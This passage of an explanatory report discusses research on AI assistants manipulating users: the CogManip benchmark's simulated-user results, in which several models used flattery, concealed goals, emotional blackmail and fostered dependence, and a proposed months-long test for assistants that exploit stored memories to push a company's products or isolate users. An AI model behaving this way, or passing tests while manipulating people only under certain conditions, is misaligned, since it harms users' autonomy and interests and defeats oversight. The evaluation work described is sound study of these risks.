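Yue, Yan and colleagues (June 2026), in *CogManip*, replaced the participants with a simulated user to test many more models. Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among emotional support, questions about rules, civic issues, shopping and life planning. GPT-4o played the user in a four-turn conversation with each of 13 models. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, taking into account the model's reasoning, which the simulated user couldn't see.

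Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30 out of 150 points, significantly more than the other nine models. These four are among the most capable models in the test, but the equally capable GPT-5.4 scored lower, so a model can be highly capable without being as manipulative. The most common strategies included flattering feedback and hiding the model's real goal, and no model flatly denied a fact.

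Yue and colleagues also scored how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement, and this score fell steeply as manipulation rose (a correlation of −0.89). That looks like the opposite of DeepMind's result, but the difference probably comes more from the use of simulated users than from how people respond to manipulation. GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations, so it may have assumed that manipulative replies work. CogManip is therefore better evidence of how models try to manipulate people than of whether they succeed.

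It also provides some evidence on limiting the assistant's aim. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for fostering dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Telling it to push an outcome or keep the user talking raised them by 0.70 and 0.36. The protective instruction also raised its scores for subtler strategies such as vagueness. Neither instruction changed GPT-5.4's effect on the simulated user much.

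### What a single conversation can't show

Neither test gave the model a long history with the person. Akbulut and colleagues list highly personalised influence and companionship as subjects for future work. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in DeepMind's controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. A model that exploits people only when its memory contains certain notes about them could pass both tests, just as Williams and colleagues' model passed standard safety tests.

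Influence can also be too weak to detect in one conversation and still matter over a year. Suppose that an assistant makes one offer a week, that users normally accept 10% of them, and that exploiting memory raises this to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from one offer per person, researchers would need about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.12 \times 0.88)}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

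people in each group. Over 52 weeks, the same two points would lead the average user to buy about one extra thing they would otherwise have refused, provided that the effect didn't wear off.

Tactics may also change over time. Even within CogManip's four turns, emotional blackmail and attempts to foster dependence appeared mainly towards the end. Lange adds that a user who reads one exchange at a time is unlikely to notice a drift over months, whereas the developer could see it in data from many users. But looking for that drift means monitoring users more closely, which gives the developer more power over them.

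### A test that lasts for months

A better test would send the assistant identical requests with and without a real user's memory. Let $M_{i,t}$ be everything the assistant has stored about person $i$ by month $t$, and let $R(q, M)$ be how often it recommends the company's option when it answers request $q$ many times with memory $M$. The effect of memory is then

$$\Delta_{i,t} = R(q, M_{i,t}) - R(q, \varnothing),$$

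where $\varnothing$ stands for no memory. If the assistant recommends the coaching plan in 22% of answers with the first month's memory, 35% with the twelfth month's and 20% with none, $\Delta$ has grown from 2 points to 15. Researchers would also count how often it mentions the union, uses a stored fear as a reason to buy, or discourages the user from asking their sister. The people scoring the answers shouldn't know which ones used memory.

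A rising $\Delta$ could have innocent causes, so the test needs several controls. All the saved memories should be tested with the same version of the model, or the effect of an update could be mistaken for an effect of memory. A third set of answers, using a stranger's memory, would show whether the person's own details matter or any notes would have the same effect. The researchers should also include requests for which the company's option really is best for that person, because recommending it more often would then be good advice. The three settings that Jarin and colleagues compared (all memory, saved notes only and everything deleted) are a useful template, but their results show that deletion doesn't reliably produce an assistant without memory, so a fresh account would be safer.

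The test would have the assistant answer copies of old requests, so no participant would receive a manipulative reply. It would show what the assistant writes, but not what the person would do in response. To learn more about that, researchers could switch memory off for randomly chosen volunteers for several months and compare their decisions with those of volunteers who kept it on. They would also need logs of the messages the assistant sent unprompted, since timing matters only in real use.

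Donated chat histories, like those Dash and colleagues used, would supply the conversations, but perhaps not the hidden profile or the exact text the assistant receives. The company would have to provide monthly copies of both and let researchers run them through the model with the same system prompt customers get. Lange argues that reviewers of a developer's monitoring should have no commercial ties to the developer and should be free to publish their findings, and the same conditions would suit this test.

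Getting consent would be difficult, because the most useful histories are also the most private. Volunteers should be able to withdraw at any time or exclude a conversation, although every exclusion may remove the kind of secret that matters most. Their histories also describe people who never agreed to take part, such as the sister in the coaching example. The company would protect those people better if it ran the test on its own secure computers and gave researchers only the scores and short, anonymised extracts instead of whole conversations.
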